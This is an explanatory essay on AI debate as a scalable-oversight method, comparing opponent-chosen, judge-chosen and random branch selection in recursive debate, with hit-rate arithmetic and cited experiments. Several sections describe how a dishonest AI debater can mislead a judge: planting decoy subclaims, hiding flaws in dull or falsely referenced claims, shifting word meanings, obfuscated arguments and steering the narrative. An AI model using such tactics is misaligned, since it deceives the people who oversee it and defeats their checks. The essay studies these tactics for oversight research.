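# Judge-directed and random branch selection in recursive debate

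## How a recursive debate narrows to one claim, and who picks it

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check themselves. Two AI debaters argue for competing answers to a question, a judge decides which of them gave the more truthful and useful information, and training rewards the winner. In a recursive debate, one debater breaks the disputed claim into subclaims, someone picks one, and the debate continues on that subclaim alone. This repeats until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to decide directly. The rest of the argument goes unexamined, so a false claim can survive if the error is in a part that nobody picked. Whether the error is found therefore depends a good deal on who picks the subclaims.

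Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Training on human ratings works as long as the rater can tell good work from bad, but a proof thousands of pages long may contain a flaw that no rater would notice. A second, equally capable system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, as may any criticism of that criticism. In a debate, the systems continue this exchange until they reach a claim that a person can judge. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment. They also expected human time to be scarce, so the judge may be a model trained to predict human verdicts. The debates are used for training, and afterwards the model can answer without one.

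"AI safety via debate" uses a question about where to go on vacation to show why a debate can be short. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They don't discuss the beaches, the February weather or the case for Hawaii. The full reason for the right answer is a tree of every relevant point and counterpoint, which is far too large to show to anyone. But one path through the tree, chosen by two strong opponents, is evidence about the whole tree, just as a single game between two strong Go players is evidence about the opening move.

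If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only carry out quick checks can in theory settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and much of the later trouble comes from that assumption.

Unstructured debates did not narrow reliably. In 2019 a team at OpenAI had people debate tricky physics questions before judges who knew less physics. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe dishonest debaters who ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak part of their case. Even smart, motivated judges who spent around an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after ten minutes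 of reading, and it turned to explicit recursion to force the argument onto one point. More recently, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment in which a weaker AI judge supervised a stronger model, and gives the opinion that, with current models and protocols, players will exploit the judge by default unless something restricts them.

### One round, step by step

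A round begins with a claim that Alice defends and Bob disputes. Alice splits the claim into subclaims that together are supposed to establish it. One subclaim is then picked and becomes the starting claim of the next round, which Alice has to split again. The splitting stops after a set number of rounds. The judge then rules on the last claim, called the leaf claim, and whoever is right about it wins the whole debate.

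The split needs an agreed rule for how the answers to the subclaims determine the answer to the claim above them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has all parties accept this aggregation rule before the debate starts. The simplest rule is that every subclaim must be true, but others are possible, such as a majority vote among published studies. People must also be able to verify that a split is valid, meaning that correct answers to the subclaims give the correct answer to the claim. Otherwise Alice could offer only true subclaims and hide the error in the step that combines them.

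*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about software might narrow to one claim. One AI system writes a large change to a program and a second reviews it. The reviewer says that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The writer traces the function through that input, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can now look up the version number and decide the debate without understanding the program.

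Barnes and colleagues use more elaborate and more symmetrical rules. Both debaters argue at the same time. Each makes a claim and backs it with two to four supporting claims, all within 250 characters. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument, and the other debater concedes or challenges each objection. The next round takes up one challenged objection. The debate ends when it reaches its depth limit or when no challenged objection remains.

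In their worked example, the dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. To support that total, the dishonest debater has to overcount somewhere in the range, and does so in the lower half, claiming 5 primes up to 10 when there are 4. The honest debater objects to that count, so the debate moves to the lower half. There the next false claim is that 2 of the numbers from 6 to 10 are prime. The judge can check those five numbers and find that only 7 is.

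### A tree with 1,024 leaf claims

The prime count is small enough to check by hand, which hides the problem of picking a subclaim. A larger tree shows it better. Suppose Alice splits every claim into 4 subclaims (the branching factor, b = 4) over 5 rounds (the depth, d = 5), which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 leaf claims. A claim is true only if all its subclaims are true, and exactly one leaf claim is false. These figures are simple arithmetic and don't come from a source.

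Alice's top claim is then false, because it depends on every leaf claim. At least one of her four first-level subclaims must also be false, because the rule would make the top claim true if all four were true. The same reasoning applies to that false subclaim and its own four parts, and so on down to the leaf claims. With a single false leaf, exactly one subclaim is false at each level, so the false claims form an unbroken line from the top claim to that leaf. Of the tree's 1,364 subclaims, including the leaf claims, 5 are false.

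A debate shows 20 of those subclaims, four per round, and the judge rules on only one of them. If every pick is the false subclaim, the candidates shrink from 1,024 leaf claims to 256, then to 64, 16, 4 and 1, and the judge sees the false one. In this example, everything under a true subclaim is also true, so after a single wrong pick the debate can no longer reach the false leaf claim, and Alice ends up defending a true one.

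The hit rate, written h, is the chance that a pick lands on a false subclaim when the claim above it is false. The detection chance is the chance that the debate ends at a false leaf claim. Detection is certain if h is 1 in every round, but with a lower h it becomes less likely with each additional round.

If Alice's top claim is true and her splits are correct, all 1,024 leaf claims are true. She then wins wherever the debate ends, provided the judge evaluates the leaf claim correctly. The method of picking branches affects only how often the debate exposes a false claim.

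### Who can make the pick

The opponent is the obvious choice to pick the claim. Bob gains by exposing Alice's lies, and with unlimited computing power he knows where they are. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes, where Alice states how many primes there are up to some huge number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob points to that half. Alice must then split that half in turn, until the dispute is about whether a single number is prime. The judge adds and subtracts the counts along the way and tests that one number at the end. Bob always picks a false claim if there is one, a hit rate of 1, so Alice does best to give the true total at the start. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob also picks, but he draws the subclaim with calculated probabilities and need not know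 which one is false.

Alice could also pick the branch herself. If her argument were false and her rewards were ordinary, she would avoid the false branch every time, and the chance of detection would be zero. Letting her pick makes sense only if the rules reward her for something else. In prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, and Alice is rewarded for showing where those probabilities are wrong.

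The judge could also choose the branch, having no stake in either side but knowing less than both. In an interview with Filan, the host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes said that a human who chose the branch would "just be guessing every time", because the human has not seen how the rest of the argument would go, while the debaters know which line of attack will expose a lie. Her objection is a reason to prefer an informed opponent, but a weaker reason to rule the judge out when the opponent has no information either.

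The last option is to pick the subclaim uniformly at random. Each of the four subclaims then has a one in four chance of being chosen, and neither debater can dispute the result.

Barnes and colleagues' rules leave open how to choose among the challenged objections. While testing the rest of the design, they let the malicious debater choose "in order to be conservative". Rules that work under the most hostile picker should work under any other. Choosing also gives the malicious debater less of an advantage than it might seem, because it can pick only objections that one debater has raised and the other has challenged. If the honest debater objects only to real errors and challenges only mistaken objections, it is right about every objection on the list, whichever one its opponent picks.

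Barnes told Filan that a dishonest debater who can freely choose the branch could still keep steering the debate into a pointless question that ends in a draw, and that she feared forced draws as much as dishonest wins. Her remedy was to deduct a little from the score of whoever chooses the branch. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is recovers the lost points by reaching it, while a dishonest debater searching a sound argument loses points at every step without finding a flaw.

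### When the opponent cannot find the flaw

All of this assumes that the honest debater knows where the error is, which is often doubtful with real systems. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is an error somewhere, but neither can find it.

The standard example is a number called RSA-2048, which has 617 decimal digits and is the product of two large primes. Quick tests such as Miller–Rabin show that such a number is composite without revealing its factors, which are hard to find. In 2026 Elon Musk said he had heard that an AI laboratory might have broken 2,048-bit RSA encryption, which depends on the difficulty of factoring such numbers. Business Standard's *Explained* found that the claim was unverified and that no laboratory had publicly demonstrated such a break. If somebody publishes the factors of RSA-2048, a longer number will work just as well as an example, as long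 as factoring stays hard.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors apart from itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have her divide the range of possible factors into intervals and claim that each one contains no factor. She only needs to cover the numbers up to the square root, and a product of two different primes has exactly one prime factor in that range. If she makes four intervals, three of her subclaims are true and one is false, as in the running example. Bob knows that one is false because he has run a primality test, but he can't tell which, because nobody has a practical method for finding roughly where the factor lies. He picks an interval, Alice divides it into four again, and he still can't tell which subclaim, if any, is false. Getting down to single numbers would take about 500 rounds (arithmetic), with Bob guessing at every one. Alice doesn't know where the factor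 is either, but she can build the argument with almost no work.

Bob could try to argue the other side by presenting the test result and a proof that the test is reliable, a reply Barnes discussed with Filan. Alice can answer that the proof contains a mistake she can't locate, which is the same complaint Bob has about her intervals. A judge could probably tell the two complaints apart in this case, because the proof is fairly short and finding an error in it would be much easier than factoring the number, but the judge would not have this clue with longer arguments.

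In one of the physics debates, Barnes played both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that, ignoring friction, the distances had to be equal, because a difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible. The dishonest side reached a different answer using Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid moves faster. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say at which step. Barnes and colleagues resist letting the honest side win on the simpler perpetual-motion argument, because the judge would then be weighing two large arguments in a field the judge doesn't understand, which is the task recursion was meant to remove.

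It is uncertain how common such arguments would be among trained AI debaters. Barnes told Filan that her team had constructed and looked over a number of them. She said this fell short of a robust experimental result but left her pessimistic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the same work as a sign that training may well drift toward obfuscation in some settings. A debater can learn to obfuscate without intending to, as long as such arguments win.

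One way to avoid this problem is to give up recursion. In doubly-efficient debate, an earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, the debater writes out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. This would be tedious but possible for the running example, which has 1,024 leaf claims, but it is infeasible for the arguments that made recursion attractive.

If the debate stays recursive and Bob faces an obfuscated argument, he picks the flawed branch no more reliably than random selection would. In the running example, his chance of picking it falls from 1 to 1/4 in every round, because he no longer has the knowledge that made him the natural picker. The judge may do better than 1/4 by sensing which branch looks weak, or worse if Alice has learned what the judge tends to find suspicious. Random selection gives a 1/4 chance whatever Alice says.

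## Letting the judge pick the branch

A judge can do better than chance without finding the flaw. In the running example, a false claim has three true subclaims and one false one. A judge who can recognise one of the true subclaims, and picks at random among the other three, picks the false one a third of the time instead of a quarter. Recognising two of the true ones raises this to half. This is the main reason for letting the judge choose when neither the judge nor the opponent can find the flaw. Random selection doesn't use what the judge knows, and the judge, unlike Alice, gains nothing from missing the error.

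### What the judge can go on

The judge may know something about the subject. A judge who knows a little physics will recognise many steps of a physics argument as textbook statements and can set them aside. A judge who doesn't know the subject may still know how arguments of that kind tend to go wrong. For example, an experienced reader of drug trials might look first at which patients dropped out.

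The debaters' objections narrow the choice further. If Bob objects to two of Alice's four subclaims and one of those two is false, a coin toss between them picks the false one half the time. Barnes and colleagues also ask the judge to assume, if a debate stops early because the debaters have conceded every objection, that the other claims have no obvious weakness. But the value of an objection depends on what Bob knows. In the RSA-2048 example, his objection to one interval is a guess, so the judge learns nothing from it.

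Contradictory answers from a debater give the judge a clue, and Barnes and colleagues designed cross-examination to expose them. One debater questions a copy of the other from an earlier point in the debate, so the answer can't depend on what happened later. The questioning takes place outside the debate, and the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes. In the prime-counting example, the dishonest debater claims there are two primes "between 5 and 10" without saying whether 5 is included. When the honest debater asks, the dishonest one has to commit to a definition and excludes 5, which makes its claim false. If it had included 5, the subclaims would no longer have added up to the total, and the honest debater could have attacked the split instead.

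Vague wording can point to a flaw too. One of the physics questions was about a piece of ice floating in water with a large air bubble inside. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water therefore spills over. "The iceberg" has two possible meanings. If it includes the air, its displacement doesn't change. If it means only the remaining ice, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that any water spills over. A judge who notices the shift in meaning knows which step to examine. But an honest debater with 250 characters to explain an unfamiliar concept will also be vague at times, so a judge who pursues every vague phrase will often end up in a sound branch.

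These physics debates give some support to Barnes's view that a human choosing the branch would only be guessing, because able judges remained unreliable even when they could interact with the debaters. But those judges had to settle the whole question, which is harder than choosing the right next step slightly more than one time in four.

### How the hit rates multiply

Let h₁ be the hit rate of the first pick, h₂ that of the second, and so on down to the last round, d. Since a single wrong pick puts the false leaf claim out of reach, the detection chance is the product of the hit rates:

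detection chance = h₁ × h₂ × … × h_d

Each hit rate is conditional on the earlier hits, so the formula doesn't assume that the picks are independent. With one false subclaim at each split, a uniform draw has a hit rate of 1/b in every round and a detection chance of (1/b)^d, which is 1 in 1,024 here. The judge does better than the draw if the product of the judge's hit rates is larger than that, which is the same as their geometric mean being above 1/b. If more than one subclaim at a split is false, the random hit rate there rises to the share of subclaims that are false, and the judge has to beat that share.

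The table gives the results for a judge who has the same hit rate in all five rounds (arithmetic).

| Hit rate per round | Detection chance | Compared with a uniform draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.03% (1 in 3,125) | about a third |
| 0.25 | 0.10% (1 in 1,024) | equal |
| 0.35 | 0.53% (1 in 190) | 5.4 times |
| 0.50 | 3.1% (1 in 32) | 32 times |
| 0.70 | 16.8% (1 in 6) | 172 times |
| 0.87 | 50% (1 in 2) | 510 times |

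Small differences in judgement compound over five rounds, in both directions. A judge who picks the right branch 35% of the time is more than five times as likely as random selection to expose the flaw, while one who is right 20% of the time is only a third as likely. The absolute chance of exposing the flaw is still low. Being right 70% of the time would be impressive for somebody who doesn't understand the argument, but that judge would still miss the flaw in five debates out of six.

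A real judge won't have the same hit rate in every round. Later subclaims are smaller and closer to something a person can check, so a plausible judge might do no better than chance in the first three rounds and reach 0.7 in the last two. That judge is nearly eight times as likely as a uniform draw to find the flaw. A single weak round can also cancel the advantage gained in the others. A judge with a hit rate of 0.35 in four rounds does worse than the draw if the rate in the remaining round is below about 0.065. If the rate is zero in any round, the judge never finds the flaw.

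An average hit rate can also mislead. Suppose a judge has a hit rate of 0.7 in half of all debates and zero in the other half. The average in the first round is 0.35, and if that rate held in every round, the detection chance would be about 0.5%. The true figure is 8.4%, because the debates that get past the first round are the ones the judge understands (arithmetic). An experiment on judges' picks would therefore have to follow debates to the end, since scoring only the first pick could badly underrate a judge like this. The same judge would still be useless against a debater who sticks to the other half of the subjects.

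### What the choice costs in reading

To pick the branches, the judge has to read all 20 subclaims over the five rounds and understand them well enough to compare them. With a random draw, the judge rules only on one leaf claim at the bottom. Checking the whole argument would mean ruling on all 1,024 leaf claims, which is the b^d queries that Li and colleagues say brute force requires.

The 20 subclaims needn't take long to read. Barnes and colleagues limit each debater to 250 characters of argument and 250 of objections per round, so both debaters together write at most 5,000 characters over five rounds, or less than two pages. The subclaims are harder to understand, because the first splits contain the largest claims, about a subject the judge may know nothing about. Recursion was meant to spare the judge from weighing such claims.

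A random draw saves less work than the ratio of 20 to 1 suggests, because each split on the path still needs a validity check. Li and colleagues use a simple algorithm for this, and a debater whose split fails the check loses immediately. That works well for formal claims, but if Alice writes in ordinary English, a person may have to read her four subclaims to see whether they establish the claim above them. The leaf claim may also make little sense by itself, so Barnes and colleagues give the judge the transcript of every round.

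Where an algorithm can check the splits, the judge could spend the time saved on more debates. A judge with time to read 20 claims could rule on the leaf claims of 20 separate random debates over the same argument, which gives a 1.9% chance of reaching the false one. A single debate in which the judge picks the branches matches this only if the hit rate is about 0.45. This calculation assumes that every claim takes equally long to read. The judge with a hit rate of 0.35, who was five times as likely as a single random debate to reach the false claim, does worse than the 20 random debates for the same amount of reading. The comparison changes if a trained model stands in for the judge, because reading time is then less of a constraint.

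Some researchers have dropped the tree altogether, accepting that the judge must read much more. In a 2023 progress update, Anthropic described an agenda, developed with New York University, in which the judge evaluates the entire argument in one continuous transcript without having to focus on a single crux. It expected this to make debate less brittle, though some questions would become extremely laborious to resolve, and others perhaps impossible.

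### Experiments with judges who could ask questions

Researchers have come closest to testing a judge's choice of branch in several experiments that let judges question the debaters or direct their attention. In the first, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue and judge hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the short excerpts they quoted. In each round the judge could write up to 750 characters to the debaters, asking questions or demanding proof, and gave a probability for each of the two answers. The judge also chose when to stop, with a small points penalty for each additional round.

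For comparison, judges also took part in consultancies, where they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. They chose the right answer in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Judges could ask questions in both, so the ten-point difference measures the effect of adding an opponent and provides little evidence about the effect of the questions.

In consultancy, the judge alone decides where to look. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of the consultant, although careful questioning did bring it out in some other cases. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge.

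The wrong verdicts in the debates suggest how a judge might pick a branch badly. In 38% of these verdicts, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held (some had both faults). A judge who misses the clues will pick about as well as random selection, and one with a false intuition can do worse. Judges also differed considerably in skill, and the best two made no mistakes in a combined 36 debates.

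Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether letting the judge intervene helps. They took questions from the same collection and used language models as debaters, with 21 human judges who had passed a training phase. In the static version, the judge read a finished transcript of three rounds. In the interactive version, the judge could comment after each round, single out a subproblem and question either debater. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, against 60% for judges who saw only the question and the answers, and the static and interactive versions gave identical results. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because judges in the interactive version could direct the debate toward whatever they were most unsure about.

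This result is discouraging for the judge's choice, but there are reasons not to rely on it too heavily. The judges had little room for improvement. In earlier work, people who could read the full story got 89% of the hard questions right, although Khan and colleagues used a cleaner subset and would expect a higher score on it. The most common cause of a wrong verdict was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually a poor choice of quotes, and a judge who hasn't read the story would have trouble asking for better ones.

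A mistake also did less harm in the experiment than it would in a recursive debate. Judges read the entire transcript in both versions, so a badly aimed question wasted a few lines and the debaters could still present everything else. In a recursive debate, a badly aimed pick removes the flawed branch for good. Still, the experiment suggests that a non-expert's sense of where to look added little to what two opposed debaters would have said anyway. It is weaker evidence about obfuscated arguments, where the debaters don't know where to look either.

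Partly because of this result, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did not test interactive debate. They used weaker language models to judge stronger ones on nine tasks with 128 questions each. The judges could ask questions only in consultancy, where they did worse than in debate on every type of task. Cutting three rounds to one made no significant difference in debate or consultancy, so two further rounds of questions helped these models little. When the consultants could choose which answer to defend, the judges were about as easily convinced by a wrong choice as by a right one.

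Two smaller findings by Kenton and colleagues bear on whether a model should pick the branch. Asking the judge to reason step by step before answering either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. They suspect that weaker judges who rely on their own reasoning disregard the better reasoning of the debaters. A judge choosing a branch would also rely on its own reasoning. The judges also tended to favour an answer because of its position, first or second, and did so more in debates than in other settings. If a model had a similar bias when picking subclaims, Alice could easily decide where on her list to put the false one.

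A judge can sometimes take an objection further than the debaters did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes a transcript in which a model judges a solution to a programming problem. Without a debate, the model retraced the three sample inputs from the problem statement and one trivial case, then accepted the solution. In the debate, a critic objected that the solution violated a lower bound for star-shaped graphs. The judge worked out the bound for itself, built and traced a test that neither debater had run, and correctly rejected the solution. This is a single transcript, chosen as an illustration, and the same set of transcripts includes one in which a strong judge fabricated something.

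Judges can also improve with training. Anthropic trained a Claude 2 judge to predict the right answers to reading questions from the arguments on both sides, while training the debaters to win. On 500 questions the judge had not seen in training, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first had learned something about evaluating arguments. In principle, one could similarly train a judge to pick branches, using arguments with planted errors. It is not known whether its skill would carry over to errors that nobody had planted.

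The accuracies in these experiments can't be used as hit rates. A judge choosing between two answers has heard both sides and would be right half the time by chance, whereas a judge picking a branch must choose among four subclaims before the detailed arguments for them exist. None of the experiments compares judge-picked branches with random ones, and no such comparison has been found elsewhere in the debate literature. One likely reason is that few people have built a protocol in which the judge picks the branch. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that in debate protocols before theirs, the opponent chose the subclaim.

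### Factory inspections in Gujarat

The closest field evidence comes from environmental regulation, where inspectors also must choose which of many places to examine. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the pollution control board of the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment began in August 2009 and covered 960 industrial plants, which had received about 1.2 inspections each in the previous year. For half of the plants, the researchers doubled the rate of inspection and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. The other half continued to receive only the inspections that the board chose to make. According to the *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018), the officials who decided whether to act against a plant did not know which group its inspection report came from.

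Doubling the number of inspections improved compliance only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose, and Duflo and colleagues suspected that poor targeting explained the weak effect. To separate the effect of the number of inspections from the effect of how they were assigned, they built a model of a regulator that receives a rough signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. In the fitted model, the board targets aggressively. Half of the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may get ten.

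In simulations with this model, inspections that the regulator assigned caused three times more abatement than the same number of random ones. The experiment didn't compare the two directly, since the treated plants received random visits on top of the regulator's own, so the threefold advantage depends on the model being accurate. Random visits also found fewer extreme violators, which is more direct evidence in favor of letting the regulator choose.

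The most encouraging detail for the judge's choice is that targeting still helped even though the board's information was poor. The scale is also similar: the board chose among 960 plants in one step, while the judge chooses among 1,024 leaf claims in five. To be three times as likely as a uniform draw to reach the false leaf claim, a judge would need a hit rate of only about 0.31 in each round (arithmetic). The comparison is loose because abatement is not the same as detection, but it gives an idea of how little a judge would need to know.

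The board could return to the same plants and build up a record of each, whereas a judge who sees an argument for the first time has no such history for any of its branches. The supplement describes one plant that went through 13 steps between September 2008 and June 2009, including four inspections, two closure orders, new equipment and a change in the production process, before the board was satisfied.

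The analogy fails most seriously on the behaviour of the inspected party. A plant's pollution comes from its boilers and production process, and reducing it means buying equipment. The owner can't move the smoke to another plant that inspectors seldom visit. Alice, however, can rewrite her argument for the same false conclusion so that the error sits under a different subclaim, which may take only a few sentences. If she knows that the judge, like the board in Gujarat, hardly ever examines branches that look clean, she will put the error in one of those.

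## How debaters can steer the judge's pick

Besides moving the error to another branch, Alice can shape the subclaims she writes, or the way she presents them, so that the judge picks a branch without the flaw. She only needs to succeed at one of the five splits, so she can put all her effort into that one. The first split is the natural choice because the judge understands its large subclaims least.

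### How Alice can hide a flaw

Suppose Alice claims that an old road bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries. She is wrong, because a flood has washed away the riverbed under one of the piers. (The bridge and everything said about it here are invented.)

Alice might include a true subclaim that looks doubtful, such as that the army drove tanks heavier than today's lorries over the bridge in 1944 without damaging it. The judge finds this hard to believe, so picks it. Alice produces the army's records, the debate continues among true claims about 1944, and nobody looks at the pier. If the decoy attracts the judge with probability p, and the judge otherwise picks evenly among the other three subclaims, the hit rate is (1 − p)/3. A decoy that works 70% of the time lowers the hit rate to 0.1, well below the 0.25 of a random draw. One that works about four times in five lowers it to 0.065, which is enough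 to cancel the gain over random selection from four rounds at 0.35.

Alice could also put the flaw in a dull, technical subclaim, such as "Foundation depths comply with clause 6.3, based on the 1988 survey." The survey is older than the flood, but a judge who doesn't know what clause 6.3 requires has no reason to pick it. A made-up reference would work just as well. The prompt for the model judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that Alice may cite results that don't exist, and tells the judge to reject any solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it. That rule suits mathematics, where Alice can write out the proof, but an argument about a bridge has to rely on surveys that nobody can repeat during the debate.

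Another option is to split a claim into parts that all sound right, even though one is false. "The weight of a lorry spreads evenly over the piers" sounds like common sense, but a lorry directly above one pier rests mostly on that pier. Alice can also use a word in two senses. "The piers are sound" might mean that the concrete has no cracks in one subclaim and that the piers stand on firm ground in another. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) list this as an open problem in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI system honest. If people rule only on leaf claims, they may never see the two uses side by side.

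Finally, Alice can control the topic. When Bob asks about the riverbed, she answers by asking why he doubts the steel. In a recursive debate, she can create the same bias by splitting her claim into three detailed subclaims about the steel and one about everything underneath. A judge who has heard mostly about steel will probably pick a subclaim about steel.

Questions from the judge don't necessarily help, because the debaters answer them as advocates. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of AI debates about disputed factual claims, instructed its debaters to answer any question from the judge in the way that best supported their own argument.

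### What dishonest debaters did in the physics debates

In the physics debates of Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debaters did several of these things and often gained control of what the team called the "narrative flow", even when the judges were capable and had an hour to spend. Many debates never narrowed. Each side repeated slightly different versions of its most convincing point, and the judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

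In one exchange about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater didn't want to answer, so it stalled by asking what "varying" meant, then asked its own question about a different part of the problem. This left the judge with two unanswered questions.

Barnes and colleagues also noticed that a debater could gain control by choosing how to approach the problem. A dishonest debater would break the question down in the wrong way, then make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. The honest debater was left attacking the opponent's account, which seemed to go worse than presenting its own case. The team's rules therefore have both debaters argue at once and let them object to the overall structure of an argument.

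Explicit recursion dealt with the dodging, because a debater can't change the subject or bury a claim under new questions when the round is about that claim alone. But recursion made ambiguity a bigger problem. If the next round is about whether the piers are sound, Alice defends the sense in which they are, although her argument needs the other sense. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater could try to tell the judge that the opponent had switched meanings. Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably, even though displacement is a fairly simple idea, and they expected the problem to be much worse with harder concepts.

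Barnes and colleagues used cross-examination to counter ambiguity. Bob may put the same question to Alice's earlier copy about ten times and show the judge whichever answer he likes. If the answers vary, he can show that Alice contradicts herself. If they don't, he knows which subclaim her definition makes false. The team found this promising in several practical examples but thought a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. By then they had replaced statistical comparisons with quick trials, mostly within the team, so their reports are careful impressions rather than measured success rates.

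Neither remedy helps much against decoys or dull subclaims. The decoy is true and clearly worded, and Alice will answer questions about it consistently. Cross-examination can expose the old survey, but only if Bob thinks to ask about it. Some newer designs also lack the protection against shifting meanings. Buhl and colleagues note this gap in prover-estimator debate and hope that later protocols can combine that design with the protection.

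### When the judge hears competing advice

Bob can help the judge see through this by giving advice too. He can tell the judge to ignore the tanks and look at the foundations, because the survey dates from 1988 and the flood came later. Alice will say that the survey is still valid and that Bob is avoiding the tanks because he has no answer to them. But Bob has pointed to something specific, and the judge can compare two dates without knowing any engineering. If Bob knows where the flaw is and can explain it in a few lines, a decoy or a dull subclaim loses most of its effect.

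How much a debater's advice helps the judge depends on who knows where the flaw is. Suppose Bob names the false subclaim if he knows it and guesses if he doesn't. Alice names a true one if she can, and guesses if neither debater knows which is false. The table shows what happens when the judge follows one debater's advice in every round of the running example (arithmetic).

| Who knows where the flaw is | How often the judge follows Bob | Hit rate | Detection chance |
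|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, and he can explain it | 90% | 0.90 | 59% |
| Bob, but he can't explain it | 50% | 0.50 | 3.1% |
| Neither | 50% | 0.25 | 0.10% |
| Only Alice | 50% | 0.125 | 0.003% |

When Bob knows where the flaw is, a judge who can't tell good advice from bad and tosses a coin between the two debaters is still 32 times as likely to expose it as a uniform draw. This strongly favours letting the judge choose. The advantage shrinks if only an expert can see the flaw. Bob may recognise from the shape of the riverbed that the pier is failing, but be unable to explain this to a judge who has never studied rivers. Faced with two confident statements, the judge may prefer the more fluent speaker. If the judge follows Bob only a quarter of the time, the flaw is no more likely to be exposed than with a random draw.

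If the argument is obfuscated, meaning neither debater can find the flaw, the advice contains no information. One of Barnes and colleagues' examples shows how Alice can do this in a count (the figures here are invented). Suppose both debaters can count small ranges exactly but can only estimate large ones, and both know that a certain large range contains 1,000 items. Alice claims 1,008. She estimates the count for each half of the range and raises both estimates equally until they add up to 1,008. Each estimate is now about 4 too high, which is less than the uncertainty in Bob's own estimates, so he can't tell which half is wrong and picks one at random. The excess in the range under debate falls from 8 to 4, then to 2 and 1, and a few rounds later Alice is probably defending a correct count.

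The judge is worst off when only Alice knows where the flaw is. This is less likely if the debaters are copies of one model, but it can still happen when one debater plants an error, because the other copy may not know where it is. A judge who trusts both debaters equally is then 32 times less likely to find the flaw than a uniform draw, because Alice's advice is designed to mislead and the other debater is guessing.

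Li and colleagues' protocol is meant to guarantee that Bob can efficiently identify a flawed subclaim in any individual false claim, whereas the guarantee of prover-estimator debate holds only on average over a range of questions. The number of human judgements Bob needs still grows with the depth of the argument, and it grows faster if a few errors can overturn the argument.

If Bob is so well informed, the judge could follow his advice every time. But then Bob is effectively making the pick, and the judge's own knowledge of the subject adds nothing. That knowledge would help most when Bob is guessing and his advice is least useful. So the competing-advice reply is a good defence of debate with an informed opponent, but a much weaker defence of letting the judge choose.

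Always following Bob is also risky when Alice's claim is true. Bob then wins only if the judge wrongly rejects a true leaf claim, so he has a reason to steer too. Suppose the judge would get 10 of the 1,024 leaf claims wrong. A uniform random draw ends at one of them about 1% of the time (10/1,024), but if Bob knows which ones they are, he can lead a judge who always follows him to one every time. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to even out over training, but worry about systematic ones, such as those caused by claims that play on people's biases or emotions. They suggest that debaters could have the right to block types of claims that people tend to get wrong.

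### How persuasive AI systems are

Everything so far assumes that Alice is good at influencing people. The best evidence that a current model could be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the topics and had about eight hours of paid time to prepare. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further. Forty-three of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, and still trailed by 4.1 points.

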